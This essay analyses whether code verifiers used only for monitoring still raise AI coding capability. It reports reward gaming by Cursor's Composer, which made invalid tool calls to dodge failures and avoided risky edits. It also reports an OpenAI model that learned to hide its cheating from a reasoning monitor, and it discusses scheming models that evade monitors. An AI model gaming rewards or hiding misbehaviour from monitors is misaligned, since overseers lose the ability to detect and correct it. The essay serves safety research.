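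In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used test results both to train a coding model and to train a verifier that chooses among its attempts. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 real programming tasks with tests, taken from projects that don't appear in SWE-bench. The researchers collected 491 runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that passed the tests, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6% with one attempt per task. They then used test results to label 2,636 runs as successes or failures, and trained the verifier on those labels. Choosing among 16 attempts with this verifier raised the score to 32.0%.

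The two gains are similar in size, 13.6 and 11.4 points, but the first isn't due to the tests alone, because the Qwen model was trained on runs by stronger models. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of the fine-tuned model's own successful runs to the training data and retrained, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

A second experiment used more structured agent software and did not use a stronger model as a teacher. Two rounds of training on the model's own accepted runs raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Lite from 19.0% to 19.7%. Using a verifier trained on labels from the same kind of tests to choose among eight attempts then raised the score to 26.3%. In this case, a rule against training the generator on verdicts would have prevented a gain of less than one point and still allowed the gain of almost seven points from selection.

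The training gain is small partly because easy tasks produce most of the accepted runs, so the model mostly practises what it can already do. Pan and colleagues reduced this bias by keeping at most two successful runs per task. Better training methods can also get more from the same verdicts. For example, the patch verifier R4P improved results more as a training reward than when it was used to select patches. The gain from training also lasts without further verification, whereas selection needs several attempts at every new task.

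Training on records of real use has had modest results so far. Wang and colleagues, who built OpenHands' second critic, used it to pick 3,673 segments of real sessions for fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model. The model solved 47.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.6% before fine-tuning and 46.2% after fine-tuning on random segments. The gain over no fine-tuning is six tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Training on segments whose code survived in full in the merged change raised the score to 50.4%.

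The same critic produced a larger gain at deployment, although with stronger generators. Only 148 of the 500 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so its gain from selecting among attempts on those tasks is about 4.7 points across the full benchmark. OpenHands includes the critic in its command-line tool, where users can set the threshold for accepting an attempt and have the agent refine its work. The company also presents the critic as a way to collect feedback that improves the agent over time, so the same product can support retries, selection and later training.

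Data from use can feed into training very quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In the company's own tests, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

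These rewards come from users, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention verdicts from Cursor's monitor among them. But a monitor may still affect the model's weights even if its verdicts aren't part of the reward. If the monitor blocks a command that an edit depends on, the edit may never work, and the user is less likely to keep it. If the company rewards edits that stay in the code, the model can learn to avoid commands the monitor blocks.

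Verdicts can also affect the weights of models that other companies build. Corrêa and colleagues point out that users tend to publish the outputs that worked, and that developers train later models on text from the web. If a verifier's verdicts influence which programs people add to public repositories, any developer who trains on those repositories is training on programs selected partly by those verdicts, even without seeing them.

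## Does "monitoring only" still separate oversight from capability?

Using a verifier only for monitoring keeps its verdicts out of the generator's training, but the verifier can still raise the system's capability. The better reason not to train on a monitor's verdicts is to keep misbehaviour detectable, which applies even if the monitor makes the system more capable.

### The argument against the line

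The case against treating monitoring only as the boundary between oversight and capability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that retries, repairs or ranks code according to a verifier's verdicts usually completes more tasks.
2. For safety purposes, capability means what the deployed system can do.
3. Developers who deploy a verifier for oversight usually let its verdicts lead to further attempts.
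4. Therefore, deploying a verifier for oversight usually raises capability, even if nobody trains on the verdicts.

The premise about retries, repair and ranking is well supported for verifiers that judge correctness, but much less so for monitors that judge authorisation. Selection has produced small gains with the strongest generators.

Whether "capability" should refer to the model alone or the whole system depends on the danger. If the worry is that an agent will break into a computer network, the whole system matters, because the agent attacks with all its tools and retries. If the worry is that someone will steal the weights, model capability is a better starting point because the thief wouldn't get the verifier, though they could still write tests and build a retry loop.

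The premise about developers' behaviour is consistent with current products. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all return refusals to the agent, which can then try something else.

Using a verifier only for monitoring therefore doesn't always leave coding capability unchanged. Some monitors may not raise it, and a developer can still defend a particular monitor by measuring its effect on capability.

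### Unchanged weights

A defender of the line can reply that the verifier leaves model capability unchanged. This lets a company reverse the gain by disconnecting the retry loop if it decides that its agent has become too capable. A company that has trained on the verdicts would have to go back to an older model.

The reply holds only if building the verifier also left the generator unchanged. Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, so the same weights are used to write and review code. Training a model to find bugs in patches may also make it better at writing them, even if the reviewer's verdicts are never used as a reward for writing code. Trębacz and colleagues don't measure this effect. A developer who wants to rely on unchanged weights would need to train the verifier as a separate model, as OpenHands did with its critics.

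### Would companies build the verifiers anyway?

Tests and critics make coding agents more useful, so companies have strong reasons to build them whatever safety researchers do. If so, a safety researcher who builds a better critic adds little capability that companies wouldn't soon have developed anyway.

*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* accepts that this reasoning can sometimes justify research, but urges "extreme caution". At some point, which varies with the kind of research, the claim that others will do the work stops being true. One person's choices can then greatly influence what the field considers acceptable.

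A commenter on the post agreed with the defender that companies will work on superhuman supervision as soon as it becomes tractable, but drew the opposite conclusion, that safety researchers should work on problems companies would neglect. The premise is clearly true for code verifiers, and it supports the commenter's conclusion at least as well as the defender's. A safety researcher adds most by building verifiers that the market wouldn't supply, such as ones that detect deliberately hidden vulnerabilities.

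Others reply that the side effects are too small to matter. One rough estimate from a forum discussion is that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored its effects on capability, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. The reasoning is that adding a tenth more people to capabilities research might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to advance capabilities.

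That estimate is a guess about research staff, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a verifier attached to every agent in a company. That effect depends on how much the verifier raises the solve rate and how many tasks the agents attempt. For example, a gain of two percentage points across a million tasks is 20,000 more completed tasks.

### Why keep monitors out of training?

A model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Either way, the monitor raises fewer alarms, so the developer can't tell which has happened. OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a monitor found cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without mentioning it there.

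In 2026, contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, debated whether training against a monitor is ever worth this risk. The debate concerned scheming, which means that a model hides its aims from its developers. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* sorts the models that a training process might produce into three groups:

- aligned models, with probability a;
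- weak schemers, which the monitor can detect, with probability w;
- strong schemers, which evade the monitor, with probability s.

Suppose that training against the monitor eliminates the weak schemers. It may also change the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers, and R is the factor by which that ratio rises. If R is 1, training removes the weak schemers and leaves the ratio alone. If R is above 1, training favours aligned models. The probability of ending up with a strong schemer is then

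s / (s + R × a).

This is no higher than s, its value without training, if s + R × a is at least 1. Since the three original probabilities add up to 1, the condition becomes

R ≥ 1 + w/a.

In the post's example, a developer finds that 60% of its trial models are weak schemers and assumes that at most 10% are strong schemers, which leaves at least 30% aligned. R would have to be at least 3. If R were only 1, training would raise the chance of an aligned model from 30% to 75%, but also raise the chance of a strong schemer from 10% to 25%.

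Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer does with a weak schemer. A developer who would catch a weak schemer and refuse to deploy it gains little from removing it, so the increase in strong schemers matters most. A developer who would deploy the model regardless cuts the total chance of deploying a schemer from 70% to 25%. The post makes a similar exception for a developer who must soon hand important decisions to an AI system, because even a weak schemer would then be disastrous.

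The formula also implies that the more often a monitor detects scheming across different trial models, the more cautious a developer should be about training against it. When w is large, there are many models for training to convert, and some may become strong schemers.

Nobody can yet measure R reliably. The post suggests building several monitors with unrelated weaknesses, training against some and testing with the others, but acknowledges that the result might not apply to behaviour that none of them measures. One commenter doubted that enough such monitors exist. They also objected that training against a monitor ruins it as a measuring tool, and that companies have an incentive to claim success once it stops raising alarms. They advised keeping monitors as far from training as possible by default.

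A reply defended training on some of a monitor's findings, especially frequent faults that each do little harm, such as a model deliberately doing poor work. Developers learn little from seeing the same failure again, and removing it makes the model more useful for safety research. This is a reasonable exception if the developer keeps other monitors out of training and uses them to check the result.

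The debate supports a narrower rule than banning all verifiers from training. A company could train its coding model on ordinary tests and use the monitors that look for sabotage or unauthorised actions only for detection. Trębacz and colleagues say training and deployment need different verifiers anyway, and warn that one verifier used for both could fail at both. A verifier used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, can tolerate false alarms, and may use extra information about the task. A reviewer for deployed code has to infer what the developer wanted and avoid wasting people's time.

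### Choosing among models with a monitor

A developer can also use a monitor to decide whether to keep a finished model. Suppose one training run in ten produces an aligned model, and the monitor passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer repeats the whole process until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, because passing multiplies the odds by nine, as with an accepted patch.

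If the developer instead trained each model to pass, and the monitor were easy to fool, nearly every model would pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned could stay close to 10%. The monitor provides more information when the developer uses it to select among models than when the developer uses it to train them.

The "monitoring only" rule, as usually stated, doesn't settle whether a developer may use a monitor's verdicts to choose which model to deploy, since the verdicts don't change any weights. Choosing this way is best-of-n selection applied to models instead of patches. It can favour a model that fools the monitor only to the same limited extent, and the verdicts likewise stop being independent evidence about whatever was selected. Repeating a full training run is also far more expensive than generating another patch.

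### Is scalable oversight mostly capabilities research?

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. Code review by models is one example, because agents write more code than people can check. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes such work as mostly capabilities research because its author wants AI systems to do simpler tasks that people feel able to judge, with broad agreement not to build more ambitious systems, such as an AI chief executive. For someone who accepts those limits, a method for supervising an AI chief executive mainly helps people build one.

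The post does support one use of AI-assisted judgment. A developer could ask both unaided people and people with AI assistance whether a system is safe, and deploy it only if both groups say it is. This uses the verdict as a filter without retries, which is the use least likely to raise capability.

According to a later addition, circularity is a more serious objection than capability. People trust the supervised system because they trust the AI assistant that helped check it, but nobody has first shown that the assistant is safe. This objection applies directly to a code reviewer that shares its weights with the generator. If the model deliberately hid a vulnerability in its code, it might also deliberately leave it out of its review.

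A critic in the comments disagreed, arguing that the risk comes mainly from training more capable models and that making a model of a given size more useful could plausibly reduce the risk of deception. If so, a verifier that helps an existing model solve more tasks would be preferable to a larger model with the same score.

The two views disagree about whether model capability or system capability matters more. A retry loop around a weaker model adds little risk if the main danger is a model competent enough to deceive its developers. But if the main danger is what people and companies accomplish with AI agents, the extra completed tasks matter about as much whether they come from a verifier or from a larger model.

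In 2026, safety researchers disagreed over a related question, whether to speed up particular capabilities on purpose. Some want AI to become good at philosophy and other reasoning without clear right answers, so it can help with alignment research before more dangerous abilities arrive. They accept that this may speed up AI progress in general, but expect safety research to benefit more.

Opponents argue that the same weaknesses hold back both kinds of research. They say fixing those weaknesses would leave less time for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as negotiating a pause in development. It also wouldn't solve the problem of trust, since people could delegate alignment research only to a system they already had reason to trust. Opponents also say it is inconsistent to claim both that these skills are easy to improve and that the side effects are negligible because companies have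 already made all the easy gains.

Difficulty checking code limits safety research and other research alike. A more reliable coding agent can run more experiments of every kind, not just safety experiments. The case for improving code verifiers as a safety measure therefore has to rest on the harm they catch, because everyone benefits from the time they save.

### Measuring side effects on capability

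*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. A method that makes a model safer only by making it better at everything does poorly by this standard, because a more capable model can also do more harm. Researchers call capability gains that are side effects of safety work capability externalities. Making an image classifier resistant to manipulated images does well, since it usually makes the classifier slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

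Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four areas, one of which is monitoring. They value monitoring because it helps operators notice hazards, and a monitor can do this without improving the agent's code. If a system also uses the monitor's verdicts to retry and repair code, it has a capability externality, and the monitor has to prevent enough harm to outweigh it.

Supporters of this standard don't count everything that makes a product more valuable as a general capability. They accept that people more readily deploy systems they consider safe, but regard this effect as small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Critics reply that unreliability is a major obstacle to using AI, so almost any practical improvement in safety also makes AI more useful. They would accept a small capability gain for a large safety gain rather than avoid capability gains altogether.

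*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this question by measuring whether more capable chat models also rank higher on various safety benchmarks. It combines the scores of 26 models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, using the direction along which the models differed most. It then correlates the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical.

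| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used to study scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used to study scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the two scalable oversight benchmarks were capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as presenting general capability gains as progress on safety, and they found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined could be used this way.

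These correlations show whether more capable models do better on a safety benchmark, which is useful for choosing benchmarks, but they don't show whether an oversight tool makes a system more capable. A model's skill at judging patches may closely track its general capability, yet if it only records its verdicts for auditors, it won't raise the coding agent's solve rate. Measuring a deployed verifier's effect on capability requires comparing the same agent with and without the verifier.

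Ren and colleagues also show how a single score can mix safety with capability. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another measure of this match, which removes the part due to accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Several benchmarks of coding-agent monitors report a score for safe completions, which has the same problem. The score rises when the agent does less damage, but also when it gets better at programming. Researchers who want to know what a monitor contributes to oversight should report harmful outcomes and completed tasks separately.

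### Do people have to find oversight useful?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that "safety requires adoption". Developers bypass a monitor that is slow, noisy or awkward, so it protects nobody. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

This is a good argument for making oversight fast and accurate, but oversight doesn't have to raise the solve rate to be either. A monitor that never starts a repair loop can still return verdicts quickly and seldom interrupt anyone. In code review, though, oversight and capability are hard to separate. Developers want comments mainly so that they can fix their code, so few would use a reviewer that found bugs but never helped repair them.

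Companies also profit from the features that encourage adoption, so high usage doesn't show that a verifier improves oversight. Better evidence would be the number of serious faults it catches that people and ordinary tests would have missed.

### Drawing the line by what the verifier checks

One alternative is to allow verifiers that check for harm or authorisation, and to treat those that check correctness as capability tools. This matches how verifiers improve capability more closely than "monitoring only" does, since retries raise the solve rate above its unaided level only when the verifier is more likely to accept a correct attempt than a wrong one.

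Labelling a verifier "monitoring only" doesn't establish that it separates oversight from capability, because a monitor of harmful actions will sometimes reject bad solutions too. For example, a database migration that deletes three tables is both unauthorised and wrong. A developer can measure the overlap by running the monitor on recorded attempts at a coding benchmark and comparing its acceptance rates for successful and failed attempts.

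Suppose the agent solves 30% of tasks unaided, and the monitor accepts 92% of successful attempts and 88% of failed ones. The precision ceiling is then about 31%, so retries could raise the solve rate by at most one percentage point. The ceiling in the earlier worked example was 79%. This check requires no new runs of the agent, but it doesn't cover the effect of returning the monitor's reasons to the agent.

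### How much oversight for how much capability?

Another approach is to accept some capability gain and require enough oversight in return. Let x be the harm that someone assigns to a one-point rise in the solve rate, relative to the benefit of delivering one point fewer wrong programs. The net benefit of a design is then

reduction in wrong programs − x × increase in solve rate.

In the earlier comparison of designs with up to three attempts, silent retries cut wrong programs by 55 points and raised the solve rate by 27. Ranking cut wrong programs and raised the solve rate by 28 points each. Retries are therefore worthwhile for anyone whose x is below about two, and ranking only if x is below one. Blocking without a retry cuts wrong programs by 63 points and lowers the solve rate by three, so it is worthwhile at any x, unless users run the tool again.

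Most software companies would set x below zero because they want a higher solve rate, while a safety researcher who worries about faster AI progress would set it above zero. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows which designs both could accept. It leaves out the severity of mistakes, which matters because one deleted database can do more harm than many faulty patches.

### Compute-equivalent gain

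A developer or regulator can evaluate the whole system with its verifier attached, instead of treating the verifier separately. They can express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, a measure from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the added technique.

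To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, a researcher measures the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the technique, then estimates the training compute C′ needed to reach the higher performance without it. The gain is C′/C. Suppose a model solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks alone and 69% with a verifier and five attempts. If a model from the same family would need 20 times as much training compute to solve 69% alone, the verifier and retries have a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on that benchmark.

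Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for several techniques from published results. Three of them involve choosing or revising solutions.

| Technique | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier chooses among 100 solutions | Mathematics | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
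| AlphaCode's methods for choosing programs | Coding | About 6 | About 0.45% | Less than 2 times |
| LATS, an agent that learns from failed attempts | HumanEval | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

They don't have high confidence in any individual estimate, and some are only lower bounds. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't make the system equivalent to a larger model in general, because more training compute tends to help with many kinds of task, while a code verifier helps only with tasks it can judge.

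The estimates come from models much weaker than today's, and selection appears to add fewer points on SWE-bench Verified as generators improve. The compute-equivalent gain needn't shrink at the same rate. If each doubling of training compute raised a strong model's score by only one point, a verifier that added two points would be equivalent to a fourfold increase in training compute.

Techniques like these require little or no training, so almost anyone with access to a model can add them. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous. For example, if a score of 60% on some test would be dangerous and verifiers might plausibly add ten points, the measures should start at 50%.

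### Do safety rules cover deployed verifiers?

Some rules already require companies to test more than the model alone. The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate those models with scaffolding, the software around a model, similar to what they expect people to use. They also agree to adjust the computation available during a test so that they don't underestimate the model. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety frameworks also provide for scaffolding in tests of dangerous capabilities. A retry loop with a verifier is a form of scaffolding, so a thorough evaluation under any of these rules would include one.

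The EU has a narrower test for companies that modify someone else's model. Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company takes on the duties of a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Adding a verifier at deployment uses no compute to train the generator. Even if the compute for training a critic counted, a critic that took as little compute to train as the mathematics verifier in the table would fall below the threshold by a factor of more than 600.

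A company could therefore raise a system's solve rate substantially without becoming a model provider under this test. It may have other duties, because the EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, and the original provider remains responsible for the model. But if the company builds a stronger verifier than the provider anticipated, the provider's evaluations may understate what the new system can do, and the compute threshold won't trigger new ones. Regulators could close this gap by requiring new evaluations whenever someone adds a verifier, retries or other scaffolding that could take a system past a dangerous capability level.
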